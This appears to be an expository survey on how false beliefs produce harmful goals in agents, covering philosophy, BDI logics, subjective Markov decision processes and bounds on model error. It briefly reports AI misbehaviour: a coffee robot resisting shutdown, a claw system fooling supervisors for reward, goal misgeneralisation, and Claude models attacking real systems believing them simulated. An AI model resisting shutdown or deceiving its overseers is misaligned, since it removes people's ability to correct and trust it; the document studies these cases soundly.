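# Goal misalignment from false beliefs, and the decision models that represent it

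## Goals that rest on false beliefs

An agent is anything, such as a person or a program, that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Because agents act on their beliefs, an agent with an acceptable aim can end up pursuing a harmful goal if it is mistaken about its surroundings, its instructions or the effects of its actions. Philosophers have discussed such cases since at least the eighteenth century. Economists and computer scientists have since built decision models that represent them by describing the world as the agent believes it to be separately from the world it acts in.

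*Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, describes a drone that is sent to deliver a pizza but whose map marks a highway as the delivery address. The drone flies there and sets the pizza down in traffic, which is dangerous even though its goal is friendly and it flies competently. Levine compares this with the more familiar worry that somebody could send the same drone out with a bomb. Safety depends on an agent's beliefs as well as its goals.

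Levine justifies describing a drone as having goals and beliefs by appealing to the intentional stance, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's proposal to describe a system in those terms when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. Such a description adds nothing for a calculator, but when a software agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do. Here, "goal" and "belief" refer only to parts of a model that predicts behaviour, and don't imply that the system has experiences.

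### The man who takes petrol for gin

The classic philosophical statement of this idea is in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature*. Hume held that a passion, his word for desires and emotions alike, does not represent anything and so, unlike a judgment, cannot be true or false. A desire can therefore be unreasonable only if it rests on the supposed existence of something that does not exist, or if the person chooses means that will not bring about the end. Even then, Hume adds, the fault lies in the judgment and not in the desire. For example, he may long for a fruit because he expects it to taste excellent, but when someone convinces him of his mistake, "my longing ceases". He likewise becomes indifferent to actions he wills only as means once he discovers that they will not produce the effect he wanted.

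Hume also notoriously thought that reason could not condemn a desire that involves no false judgment, not even a preference for the destruction of the world over the scratching of a finger. Many philosophers reject this, but one can reject it and still accept that some desires depend on a belief, which is all that matters here.

In *Internal and external reasons*, Bernard Williams (1979) describes a man who wants a gin and tonic and believes that the petrol in front of him is gin. Williams asks whether the man has a reason to mix it with tonic and drink it.

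Williams argued that the man has no reason to drink what is in the bottle and only thinks he has, which is surely what a bystander would tell him. One argument that he does have a reason is that, if he drinks, his desire for gin and his belief that this is gin explain his action in the way that reasons do. The explanation would have had the same form if the bottle had held gin. Williams replied that this treats reasons as a matter of explanation alone, when they also concern what a person could correctly conclude by deliberating. But he conceded that the man, if he drinks, acts rationally relative to his false belief.

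Later philosophers have tended to distinguish two senses of "reason". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) defines objective reasons as the facts that count for or against an act, the ones an informed adviser would take into account, and subjective reasons as things the agent believes that might make the act reasonable. The man with the petrol has a subjective reason to drink it but no objective one. An older entry in the same encyclopedia reaches the same conclusion about someone who mistakes petrol for water.

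The division leaves open which kind of reason settles what a person ought to do, so the dispute continues. Judith Thomson imagined someone who comes home and flips a light switch, which through an unforeseeable coincidence causes a flash next door that badly burns a neighbour. Given all the facts, the person ought to have left the switch alone. Many find that verdict hard to accept. "Perspectivists" avoid it by holding that a fact bears on what you ought to do only if it lies within your epistemic perspective, for instance because you know it or are in a position to know it.

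The study of misdirected goals does not have to settle which view is right. Any adequate model must represent both the man's beliefs, which are needed to predict what he will do, and the facts, which are needed to work out what will happen to him.

### Goals, beliefs and world-models

A *final goal* is what an agent values for its own sake. A *derived goal* is one the agent adopts because it believes that reaching that goal serves a final goal. Williams noticed that the man in his case has both kinds. The man wants gin, and he wants to drink what is in this bottle only because he falsely believes it is gin. His desire for gin does not depend on that belief.

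Derived goals, which an agent pursues as steps toward another goal, need not rest on false beliefs. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) describes a robot whose task is to fetch coffee. To do this, it must acquire beans, operate the espresso machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off before the coffee arrives. The paper identifies derived goals by asking whether the robot would still take a step if the result of that step were guaranteed anyway. If it would not, it was taking the step for the sake of the coffee. Resisting shutdown meets this test. The goal is unwelcome but involves no error, because the robot is right that it cannot fetch coffee once someone has switched it off.

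The standard formal setting for an agent with incomplete information is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. At each step, the agent cannot see the state of the world directly. It receives a noisy, partial observation of that state and chooses an action. The world then moves to a new state, which depends on the old state, the action and chance. An agent's *belief* is the set of probabilities it assigns to the hidden states. Its *world-model* is its account of which states produce which observations and of what its actions do. Its *policy* is a rule for choosing an action after each history of observations. The *objective process* is how the environment actually responds to actions, whatever the agent believes.

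In Levine's notation, with the two steps of the update combined, the belief changes like this:

$$q_t(z) \;\propto\; p(x_t \mid z)\,\sum_{z'} T(z \mid z', a_{t-1})\, q_{t-1}(z')$$

The rightmost factor, $q_{t-1}$, is the agent's belief about the previous state $z'$. The transition rule $T$ is the agent's model of what its action $a_{t-1}$ does, and the sum uses this model to turn the old belief into a prediction about the new state $z$. The agent then observes $x_t$. The observation rule $p$ gives the probability of that observation in each possible state, and the agent multiplies its prediction for each state by that probability. The sign $\propto$ means that the results still need scaling to add up to one.

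The drone shows how this can go wrong without any slip in the calculation. Suppose that its position sensor returns exactly the coordinates that the map lists for the customer's door. According to the drone's world-model, those coordinates are just what it should observe at the door, so the update makes it more confident that it has arrived. The update is correct. But the recursion revises $q$ and leaves $p$ and $T$ alone, so a mistake in the world-model goes straight through into the belief. (Real agents can revise their world-models too, and Levine sets this complication aside.)

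A *utility function* assigns a number to every complete course of events, and here it expresses the agent's final goal. The expected utility of a policy is the average of these numbers, weighted by how probable each course of events is under that policy. If the probabilities come from the agent's world-model, the result is the policy's *subjective value*, which the agent maximises. If they come from the objective process, the result is its *objective value*, which is what the policy is really worth by the agent's own standards. The drone's flight to the highway has a high subjective value and a low objective one. The model is an idealisation, since exact updating and a search through every possible future would take far more computation than any real agent has, but it is useful for seeing where an error enters.

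### What the belief can be wrong about

False beliefs can be sorted by subject. The simplest concern the present state of the world, such as what is in the bottle or which place the map's label belongs to. They include mistakes about identity. In an example that Ward and colleagues take from the philosophical literature, Louis sets out to kill his uncle, grows so nervous on the way that he loses control of his car, and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he did not kill him intentionally, because he did not believe that the pedestrian was his uncle. Ward and colleagues draw one causal model of what Louis believes and another of the facts, and his intentions depend on the model of his beliefs.

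An agent can also know the current state of the world but be wrong about what its actions will do. Hume's insufficient means and Thomson's light switch are both examples. In the formula, this error is in $T$.

A third kind of false belief is about what the principal wants, the principal being the person or organisation the agent acts for. A well-meaning assistant can misread an instruction, or fail to realise that its employer would hate a certain side effect. Such false beliefs can be hard to distinguish from wrong goals. For example, inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods that infer a utility function from someone's behaviour. If the method starts from a wrong assumption about how people choose, it can infer a utility function that the person would disown, and a system that then maximises it will do harm. Whether the system has a false belief or a wrong goal seems to depend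 on how it uses the inferred function. If it treats the function as an estimate of what the person wants, and would revise it on better evidence, it has a false belief. If it has adopted the function as its final goal, it has a wrong goal, and learning that the goal came from a mistake would not lead it to change the goal.

Finally, an agent may be wrong about whether its situation is real. In most of the 2026 incidents in which Claude models attacked real systems, the models thought the systems were simulated. This error is broader than the drone's, which concerns a single address, because an agent that thinks it is in a simulation may discount all the harm its actions cause.

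The same mathematics can represent all of these categories. Levine points out that an agent unsure of how its actions work can carry that uncertainty inside the hidden state, and the same method would cover what the principal wants and whether the situation is real. Keeping the categories apart is still useful in practice because different evidence corrects each one. The man can sniff the bottle, and an agent can try an action on a small scale or ask its principal what she meant. Whether the situation is real is harder to check from the inside, since a good simulation produces much the same observations as the real thing.

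### The correction test

Harmful goals can also have sources other than false beliefs, and the remedies differ. To help separate them, this report uses a correction test, which asks whether the agent would still have grounds for the derived goal if its false belief were replaced with a true one and its final goal stayed the same. The test is a working device, not an established criterion, though Hume's remark about the fruit already contains the idea. The drone gives up the highway once its map is corrected, but the coffee robot still resists shutdown because it had no false belief to correct.

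A wrongly specified reward is a different problem from a false belief held by the system. In reinforcement learning, developers train a system by scoring its behaviour. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, call the reward misspecified to the extent that the scores fail to match what the designer actually prefers. They cite a system that was supposed to learn to grab a ball with a claw, with human supervisors judging its attempts. It learned instead to place the claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like grasping, and the supervisors rewarded it. Here the supervisors held the false belief. More accurate information about where the ball was would have given the system no reason to change, because the trick was earning the reward.

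Goal misgeneralisation is harder to distinguish from misalignment caused by false beliefs. The reward is correct, but the system learns a different goal that coincides with the intended one during training. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a 2025 paper on the dangers of AI agency, repeats a well-known example from a video game. Developers reward an agent for collecting a coin, and it learns to go to the end of the level, where the coin was during training. Because the agent remains competent, nobody sees the difference until the two goals call for different actions.

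*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know in advance. During training, a partner bot showed it the right order. The researchers then substituted a partner that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent kept following the partner and was penalised repeatedly, although it could observe the penalties directly.

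One could also describe this agent as having a good goal, to visit the spheres in the right order, and a false belief that its partner knows the way. The agent's behaviour did not change when it received penalties indicating that the partner was wrong. This is evidence against the false-belief description but does not refute it, because an agent might be unable to learn from such penalties. Levine notes that behaviour can never determine which description is correct without further assumptions, since the same behaviour fits many pairings of a goal with a world-model.

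The definition that Shah and colleagues use does not settle the question either. They attribute to a system whatever goal its behaviour fits, without requiring the system to represent that goal internally. If the pizza drone's developers had trained it on accurate maps, it might well count as a case of goal misgeneralisation by that standard, because its flight perfectly fits the goal of delivering to the highway. The correction test draws a distinction here that a purely behavioural definition does not.

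Plain incompetence differs from acting on a false belief, because an agent with a false belief can still plan and act well given that belief. When Shah and colleagues turned the agent's view of the spheres upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. Ngo and colleagues show why repairs depend on whether the fault is in a system's beliefs or its goal. They describe PlaNet, a planning system with three learned parts: an estimate of the current state, a transition model that predicts what actions will do, and a reward model that scores the predicted results. False beliefs are in the first two parts, and a wrong goal is in the third. Improving the transition model will usually improve the system's behaviour, but if the reward model is biased, it can make the behaviour worse, because the system plans more competently towards the wrong goal.

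The correction test has limits. If a goal rests on two false beliefs, either of which is enough to sustain it, correcting only one will not change the goal. An agent may also continue with a plan out of inertia after the grounds for it have gone, although Hume assumed that desires yield the moment we see our mistake. Even when an agent does drop a goal after a correction, its final aim may be unacceptable. If Levine's drone carried a bomb and had the same faulty map, correcting the map would still make it abandon the highway, but it would then fly to the address where its operator wanted the bomb to go.

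## How an agent adopts, keeps and drops goals because of what it believes

Correcting a false belief removes the reason for a goal based on it, but an agent may still pursue that goal. Whether it stops depends on how its beliefs create, sustain and end its goals. For example, a hospital delivery robot might have the final goal that patients get the medicine they need. Because its stock list is out of date, it believes that ward 3 has run out of insulin and adopts the derived goal of taking the pharmacy's last box there. In fact, ward 3 has a full fridge, and ward 5 needs the box.

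### From desire to action

In *The role of beliefs in goal dynamics*, Castelfranchi and Paglieri (2007) analyse how a desire turns into an intention. In slides for an earlier talk with the same title, Paglieri and Castelfranchi (2006) set out the stages of their model and claim that an agent cannot activate, maintain, choose, plan for or pursue any goal without beliefs that support it, though these beliefs may be implicit.

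A desire becomes active when a belief triggers it. Sometimes this happens by association, as when the smell of smoke makes someone want to leave the building. In other cases the goal is conditional from the start. The robot wants to restock any ward that has run out, so when it believes ward 3 has run out, it adopts the goal of restocking ward 3. If that belief is false, the robot has no reason to pursue the goal. If the ward had run out but the list showed a full fridge, the robot would fail to adopt a goal it should have.

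Next, the agent drops any goal that it believes is impossible, already achieved or bound to come about without its help. In the model, it keeps every other goal, even if it has never considered whether one of these conditions holds, so ignorance can do as much harm here as error. The robot is even worse off, because the belief that created its goal also prevents it from noticing that the ward already has what it needs. Conversely, an agent that falsely believes a goal is impossible drops a goal worth having.

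The agent then chooses among the goals that remain. It rejects those it believes would take too many resources, and when it believes two goals conflict, it prefers the one it believes is more valuable or urgent. The robot sees no conflict because it doesn't know about ward 5. Even if both wards had needed insulin, a false belief about urgency could have led the robot to take the box to the patient who could wait.

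Before acting, the agent checks its plan. It must believe that the action will achieve the goal, and it must not believe that it lacks the skill or that conditions are wrong. Williams's man with the petrol makes his mistake at this step, because he falsely believes that drinking from the bottle will get him gin. An agent that wrongly believes it lacks the skill never acts on its goal.

Once the agent acts, the results can lead it to revise its beliefs and its plan. Castelfranchi's later paper *Intentions in the Light of Goals* separates the action an agent intends from the outcome that motivates it, and either can fail. The robot succeeds in delivering the box to ward 3, as a sensor on the shelf confirms, but the outcome fails because no patient is better supplied than before. If the robot monitored only its deliveries, it would record a success.

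This account is a conceptual analysis, not an experimental result, and Paglieri and Castelfranchi list several doubts about it themselves. Agents may plan before they choose, several stages may run in parallel, and emotional arousal may activate a goal without any belief. The last possibility matters most here, because there would be no belief to correct in order to remove the goal.

### When to let go

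Castelfranchi (1996), in *Reasons*, argued that supporting beliefs govern how agents revise their goals as well as how they form them. But an agent that dropped a goal as soon as it lost one of the beliefs supporting it would constantly reopen its decisions and get little done. The philosopher Michael Bratman therefore gave intentions a role of their own, as partial plans that an agent is committed to carrying out. His work inspired the belief-desire-intention (BDI) models of artificial intelligence, which have to specify what ends a commitment.

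One influential answer is the *persistent goal* of Cohen and Levesque's *Intention is choice with commitment*, which appeared in 1990. Creel (2005), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, gives the definition as follows:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{P-GOAL}(x,p)\;\equiv\;&\text{GOAL}(x,\text{LATER}\,p)\;\wedge\;\text{BEL}(x,\neg p)\\
&\wedge\;\text{BEFORE}\big(\text{BEL}(x,p)\vee\text{BEL}(x,\Box\neg p),\;\neg\text{GOAL}(x,\text{LATER}\,p)\big)
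\end{aligned}
$$

In words, agent $x$ wants $p$ to become true later, believes that $p$ is false now, and will keep wanting this at least until it believes either that $p$ is true or that $p$ will never be true (the box means "always").

Let $p$ be "the pharmacy's box is in ward 3". When the robot is halfway down the corridor, a nurse tells it that ward 3 has plenty of insulin, and it believes her. But the box is not in ward 3 yet, and nothing prevents the robot from taking it there. The robot therefore has no permitted reason to drop the goal $p$, so it continues to the ward.

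Cohen and Levesque also have a relativised version, which ties the goal to a further condition $q$, such as the agent's reason for having the goal. The agent may then also drop the goal if it comes to believe that $q$ is false. If $q$ is "ward 3 has run out", the robot can drop the goal after the nurse's remark. But if the designer wrote $q$ as "the stock list shows none in ward 3", which is the robot's evidence rather than its reason, the robot would still deliver the box because the list still shows none.

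Cohen and Levesque also tried to show that persistence leads to success. They prove that $p$ will eventually come true if the agent has $p$ as a persistent goal, never believes $p$ when it is false, and does not, before dropping the goal, come to believe that $p$ will never happen. The proof assumes that no agent keeps a persistent goal forever, so the agent must drop it at some point. Under these conditions it can do so only by coming to believe $p$, and $p$ must then be true because the agent never believes it falsely. The theorem doesn't require the agent's actions to help bring about $p$, and Creel reports that Munindar Singh pointed out an absurd consequence. Singh could have the persistent goal that Helmut Kohl, the German politician, be on top of Mount Everest. If Singh also met the other conditions, the theorem would imply that Kohl will eventually be on the summit, even if nobody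 tries to get him there.

Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, treat intention as a basic attitude alongside belief and goal, and define three ways an agent can be committed to an intention. A *blind* agent keeps an intention until it believes it has achieved it. A *single-minded* agent also drops the intention once it no longer believes success is possible, even if it doesn't believe success is impossible. An *open-minded* agent keeps the intention only while what it intends is still one of its goals.

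The table shows what the robot does with its goal under each rule when it comes to believe one of three things.

| Commitment | "The box is in ward 3" | "The box can never get to ward 3" | "Ward 3 never ran out" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | Drops it | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| Single-minded | Drops it | Drops it | Keeps it |
| Persistent goal | Drops it | Drops it | Keeps it |
| Relativised to "ward 3 has run out" | Drops it | Drops it | Drops it |
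| Open-minded | Drops it | Drops it | Drops it if the news changes its goals |

The blind agent's response to an impossible delivery needs a qualification, because Rao and Georgeff's other axioms let an agent intend only what it believes it can achieve. A blind agent that satisfies them therefore cannot come to believe that delivery is impossible while it still intends to deliver. It would have to go on believing that it could succeed, whatever it saw in the corridor. Its intention would sustain its belief, even though an agent should decide what to intend based on what it believes.

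Open-minded commitment looks better. It ends the intention when the goal ends, but it doesn't specify when a false reason ends the goal. A designer has to supply that link between reason and goal, which a relativised goal makes explicit. Neither open-minded commitment nor a relativised goal helps until the robot hears from the nurse.

Rao and Georgeff, who also assume that no agent holds an intention forever, prove that a blindly committed agent will eventually *believe* it has achieved what it intends. To prove that it will actually achieve it, they must also assume that its beliefs are true, and they admit that real agents often cannot meet this condition. Even true beliefs about whether a delivery has succeeded would not prevent the robot's mistake. If it knew everything about corridors and boxes and was wrong only about ward 3's fridge, it would still reliably take the insulin to the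 wrong ward.

An agent can also drop a good goal because of a false belief. For example, the robot might meet a locked door, wrongly conclude that there is no other route, and abandon a delivery that a ward needs. Shapiro and Brewka, in *Dynamic Interactions Between Goals and Beliefs*, think the agent should take up the goal again when it learns of the other route, and they knew of no earlier framework that had considered the question. Their agent keeps a record of what others have asked it to do. It works through the requests by priority and adopts as many as it currently believes can be achieved together, so a request that once looked impossible can become a goal again. But a request leaves the record only when the requester cancels it. If someone had mistakenly asked the robot to take the box to ward 3, the robot would not drop the goal just because it discovered that the fridge was full.

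### How often to reconsider

An agent learns that its reasons for a goal no longer hold only if it checks, and checking takes time. *Introducing The Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) describes a simulated world for studying such trade-offs. A robot on a grid earns points by filling holes with tiles, while holes appear and disappear unpredictably. The experimenter can adjust both the robot and its world.

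In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) ran experiments in a simplified Tileworld. Their "bold" agents completed their current plan before reconsidering it, and their "cautious" agents reconsidered at every opportunity. The agents' performance depended on how often they reconsidered, how fast the world changed, how much information they had and how likely their actions were to work.

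Neither policy is best everywhere, because a cautious agent keeps deliberating without changing its plan when little happens, while a bold agent in a fast-changing world spends its time walking towards holes that have already closed. Time-consuming planning favours boldness, since the agent could have been scoring during each reconsideration.

Tileworld's developers later repeated and extended these experiments in an enhanced version of the simulation, and found that the value of sticking to a plan depended significantly on the environment. Other researchers proposed that an ideal agent would deliberate exactly when doing so would change its intentions. No agent can fully meet this standard, because it would have to know the result of its deliberation in advance.

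These experiments are now mainly of historical interest. They used simple programs on a grid, and their results suggest that the best rate of reconsideration differs from one setting to another. They also studied targets that were good when the agent chose them, such as a hole that later closed, whereas the robot's reason for taking insulin to ward 3 was false from the start. Because nothing in the hospital has to change for that goal to be a mistake, a robot that reconsiders only when it notices a change may never revisit it. Even a robot that reconsidered at every step would reach the same conclusion each time if it kept consulting the same stock list.

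### Putting belief before desire

In standard BDI logics, the designer fixes an agent's desires and intentions in advance and only then checks whether they are consistent. Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2015), in *The Rationale behind the Concept of Goal*, derive them from beliefs and preferences instead. They use a defeasible logic, in which new information can overturn an earlier conclusion. Its "outcome rules" list what an agent would accept in a given context, best first. In their example, Alice would most like to spend Saturday visiting John. Failing that, she would visit her parents, who live near him, and failing that she would watch a film at home:

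$$\text{saturday} \;\Rightarrow_{\text{OUT}}\; \text{visit John} \;\odot\; \text{visit parents} \;\odot\; \text{watch film}$$

Under a separate belief rule, Alice cannot visit John if he is away. All three outcomes are desires, and her goal is the one she prefers most, visiting John. Her intention is the best outcome on the list that does not conflict with her beliefs, so once she believes that John is away, she intends to visit her parents. In this logic, a belief always overrides a conflicting desire, which prevents wishful thinking. However much Alice wants to see John, she can't plan to visit him while she believes he is away.

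This keeps her desires from changing her beliefs, but it doesn't protect her from false beliefs. If John is at home after all, she will still drive to her parents' house. Because beliefs always override desires, a single false belief is enough to rule out the afternoon she would have liked most.

An agent can also acquire a new goal by combining a goal it already has with a belief. Governatori and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to go to Madrid, believes that Madrid is in Spain, and so acquires the goal of going to Spain. In the same way, someone who wants to visit Lisbon and thinks it is in Spain acquires the goal of going to the wrong country. Rules that derive goals this way need limits even when the beliefs are true. If an agent adopted every believed consequence of its goals as a goal, a patient who intends to have a tooth filled and believes it will hurt would also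 intend the pain. Rao and Georgeff designed their logic to avoid this.

### Goals that change by accident

People also sometimes simply muddle their goals. Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind*, model an agent that starts with a goal $g_0$ and at each step $t$ acts on a current goal $g_t$. With probability $\varepsilon$, the current goal switches. If the agent has the right goal, a similar but wrong one replaces it, and if it has a wrong one, the right one returns. Assuming that a corrupted goal always differs from the original, the chance that the agent has the wrong goal after $t$ steps is

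$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1-(1-2\varepsilon)^t\right).$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the value that gave the best fit in the experiment with mistaken goals, the probability that the agent is pursuing the wrong goal is 20% after one step and 32% after two. It approaches one half in the long run, which would be implausible for a long task. Each slip lasts five steps on average.

In that experiment, participants watched an agent stack lettered blocks to spell one of five words and guessed which word it had in mind. In one sequence the agent meant to spell "pear" but stacked "paer". Participants recognised "pear" as soon as all four letters were in the tower. A baseline model in which only individual actions could go wrong favoured "reap", because that word took fewer steps to reach from "paer". The full model also allows for short-sighted plans and clumsy actions. Across all 16 sequences, it had a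 correlation of 0.86 with the average judgements of 27 participants, and it fitted best where the agent had muddled its goal. This is evidence that people allow for such slips when they interpret others, but the experiment didn't measure how often agents make them.

A slip and a goal soundly derived from a false premise can produce the same behaviour for a while, but they end for different reasons. In the model, an agent that has slipped returns to the right goal by chance, with the same probability at every step, whatever it has observed. The insulin robot's goal does not correct itself by chance, but a single piece of new information can lead the robot to drop it if its commitment allows.

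One of Alanqary and colleagues' examples of a muddled goal could be either a slip or a false belief. Someone spelling a word wonders whether it is "firey" or "fiery". If she knows the answer but still writes "firey", she has slipped and will probably get it right next time. If she falsely believes that "firey" is correct, she will keep writing it until someone corrects her.

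## Modelling the believed world and the actual world side by side

"Subjective decision model" is an umbrella term, not the name of a standard formalism. It covers any model of choice that states the agent's world-model separately from the objective process. Researchers in several fields have built such models with little attention to each other's work. Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen (2026), in *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology*, note that economists and cognitive scientists who study causal beliefs rarely cite one another, although both use the same kind of diagram.

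### From Savage to the subjective Markov decision process

These models descend from the theory of subjective expected utility that the statistician Leonard Savage published in the 1950s. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had already shown that an agent whose preferences among lotteries satisfy four axioms behaves as if it maximised expected utility. Their theorem, which Levine also presents, defines a lottery as a probability distribution over outcomes, so it takes the probabilities as given. Savage showed that if an agent's choices among uncertain acts satisfy his axioms, they reveal both how much it values each outcome and how probable it considers each state of the world.

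Those probabilities are the agent's own beliefs, and Savage's theory doesn't compare them with the facts. The pizza drone could satisfy every axiom and still head for the highway. To represent its mistake, a model needs a second set of probabilities, which describes what actually happens.

*Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2015) represents the actual world and the agent's beliefs about it in one model. It starts from an ordinary Markov decision process, which is a POMDP in which the agent can see the current state. The process has a transition function $Q$, which gives the probability of each next state after each action, a payoff function, and a discount factor that makes later payoffs count for less. A *subjective* Markov decision process adds a family of transition functions $Q_\theta$, the ones the agent considers possible. If $Q$ is not in that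 family, the agent's model is misspecified, and the agent cannot learn $Q$ however much it observes.

In one of their examples, a monopolist sets a low or a high price in each period and sells either one unit or none. A sale in one period makes a sale in the next more likely, but the monopolist believes that past sales make no difference. A sufficiently patient monopolist who knew the truth would always charge the low price, because today's sale helps tomorrow's. The mistaken one picks whichever price it thinks will earn more now. Both want the same profits, and the model contains only one payoff function, so the mistaken monopolist's error is in the transition function it believes to be true.

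*On Existence of Berk-Nash Equilibria in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* (2022) restates another of their examples, in which a saver thinks that shocks to her productivity and shocks to her enjoyment of spending are independent when they are correlated.

### The general form

The drone cannot observe its own location, so its model needs hidden states. The agent's world-model, $M=(p,T)$, consists of an observation rule $p$, which here also gives the probabilities of the first state, and a transition rule $T$. The objective process, $M^*=(p^*,T^*)$, has the same two parts, but its probabilities may differ. The utility of a complete course of events $\tau$, including hidden states, is $u(\tau)$.

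Once the agent has a policy $\pi$, the world-model assigns a probability to every course of events. Written one step at a time, Levine's formula for it is as follows, where $z_t$ is the hidden state at step $t$, $x_t$ the observation, $a_t$ the action and $h_t$ everything the agent has seen and done so far:

$$P_M^{\pi}(\tau)=p(z_1)\,p(x_1\mid z_1)\,\pi(a_1\mid h_1)\;\prod_{t=2}^{N}\Big[T(z_t\mid z_{t-1},a_{t-1})\;p(x_t\mid z_t)\;\pi(a_t\mid h_t)\Big]$$

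Replacing $p$ and $T$ with $p^*$ and $T^*$ gives the actual probabilities, $P_{M^*}^{\pi}(\tau)$. The policy stays as it was, because it responds only to the agent's own history, which the agent has in either world. The subjective and objective values of the policy are then

$$V_M(\pi)=\sum_\tau P_M^{\pi}(\tau)\,u(\tau),\qquad V_{M^*}(\pi)=\sum_\tau P_{M^*}^{\pi}(\tau)\,u(\tau).$$

Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy with the highest subjective value, which is the one the agent chooses.

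Two quantities measure the damage. The *shortfall*, $V_M(\hat\pi)-V_{M^*}(\hat\pi)$, is how far the result falls below what the agent expected. The *loss*, $\max_\pi V_{M^*}(\pi)-V_{M^*}(\hat\pi)$, is how much better the agent could have done with a true model. A drone that underestimates the headwind has a shortfall because it arrives later than it expected, but its loss is zero if no other route would have been faster.

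### The drone in numbers

Suppose dropping the pizza in a yard is worth 10, dropping it on a road is worth −200, and returning home with it is worth 0. The drone is hovering over the labelled address and is 99.9% sure there is a yard below, but there is actually a road.

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{subjective value of dropping}&=0.999\times 10+0.001\times(-200)=9.79\\
\text{objective value of dropping}&=0\times 10+1\times(-200)=-200
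\end{aligned}
$$

| | Yard | Road | Value of dropping | Value of returning home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World-model | 99.9% | 0.1% | 9.79 | 0 |
| Objective process | 0% | 100% | −200 | 0 |

The utilities 10 and −200 appear in both calculations, and only the probabilities differ. The drone's utilities give the road enough weight, since they make a pizza on the road twenty times as bad as a successful delivery is good. It drops the pizza because it assigns that outcome a probability of only one in a thousand. The shortfall is 209.79, and the loss is 200, because with a true model the drone would have gone home.

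Dropping is better whenever the drone's probability that it is over a yard is above 200/210, or about 95.2%. To change its decision, the drone would need evidence about fifty times as likely over a road as over a yard. Increasing the penalty would also work, but it would have to go from −200 to past −9,990 before a drone this confident turned back.

### How far a wrong model can mislead

The drone's error is nearly total, but most world-models are only slightly wrong. The *simulation lemma*, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, bounds the gap between subjective and objective value in terms of the size of the model's error. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) gives proofs for several settings. In the simplest, the agent sees the state and receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each of $H$ steps, with no discounting.

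Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest share of probability that the world-model puts in the wrong place in any single step. If the model gives two next states probabilities of 70% and 30% when the truth is 60% and 40%, that share is 0.1. Let $V_h(s)$ be the subjective value of following a policy from state $s$ at step $h$ onwards, $V^*_h(s)$ its objective value, and $P$ and $P^*$ the believed and actual transition probabilities under that policy. The reward at step $h$ is the same in both values and cancels, which leaves

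$$V_h(s)-V^*_h(s)=\sum_{s'}\big(P(s'|s)-P^*(s'|s)\big)V_{h+1}(s')+\sum_{s'}P^*(s'|s)\big(V_{h+1}(s')-V^*_{h+1}(s')\big).$$

The first sum is the cost of being wrong about the next state. With steps numbered from 0, the agent can earn between 0 and $H-h-1$ afterwards, so misplacing a share $\varepsilon$ of the probability changes the value by at most $\varepsilon(H-h-1)$. The second sum is an average of the gaps one step later, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. Applying the same argument to that gap, and so on to the last step, gives

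$$|V_0-V^*_0|\;\le\;\varepsilon\,\big[(H-1)+(H-2)+\dots+1+0\big]=\varepsilon\,\frac{H(H-1)}{2}.$$

A longer horizon therefore does harm in two ways, since the model can be wrong at more steps and an early error affects every reward that follows. With discounting, $1/(1-\gamma)$ replaces $H$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) likewise describes the growth as quadratic in this effective horizon. The survey adds that errors in the reward function are less severe than errors in the transition model. Reward errors only add up from step to step, because a wrong estimate of one reward does not make the agent predict the wrong states.

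Over long horizons the bound becomes useless, because it can exceed the most the agent could possibly earn. Lobel and Parr traced this to double counting. The proof lets the model misplace a fresh share $\varepsilon$ at every step, until it has misplaced more than all the probability there is. They instead track how much the believed and actual distributions over states still overlap. At least a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of the overlap survives each step, so after $t$ steps at least $(1-\varepsilon)^t$ remains, and the gap is at most

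$$H-\frac{1-(1-\varepsilon)^H}{\varepsilon}.$$

For a model that misplaces 1% of the probability at each step, the two bounds are as follows.

| Steps (and most the agent can earn) | Original bound | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 49.5 | 36.6 |
| 1,000 | 4,995 | 900 |

Lobel and Parr use a two-state world to show that the tighter bound cannot be improved. In one version of their example, an agent believes that it will stay in a state that gives a reward of 1 per step, but at each step it has a 1% chance of moving to a state that gives no reward and has no exit. Over 100 steps, the agent expects a total reward of 100 but receives 63.4 on average.

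The bound so far limits how much a single policy's value can differ between the believed world and the actual world. The loss is the difference in actual value between the best policy and the one the agent chooses. It can be up to twice the bound, because the agent may undervalue the best policy by the full amount of the bound and overvalue its chosen policy by the same amount.

The drone example shows that this gives little protection against a large error in one place. For a single choice, the lemma's reasoning caps the gap at the misplaced probability times the difference between the best and worst outcomes. The drone misplaces 0.999 of its probability, and its outcomes range from −200 to 10, so the cap is $0.999\times 210=209.79$, which is exactly its shortfall. Because $\varepsilon$ measures the worst-case error, it stays large even if the drone's map is right about every other address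 in the city and its average error is tiny.

The survey gives a second version of the lemma for models learned from data. Its bound has one term for the model's bias and another for how far the agent's policy departs from the policy that collected the data. A model that has been accurate on a drone's usual routes therefore offers less assurance once the drone flies elsewhere.

### Errors in the goal and errors in the belief

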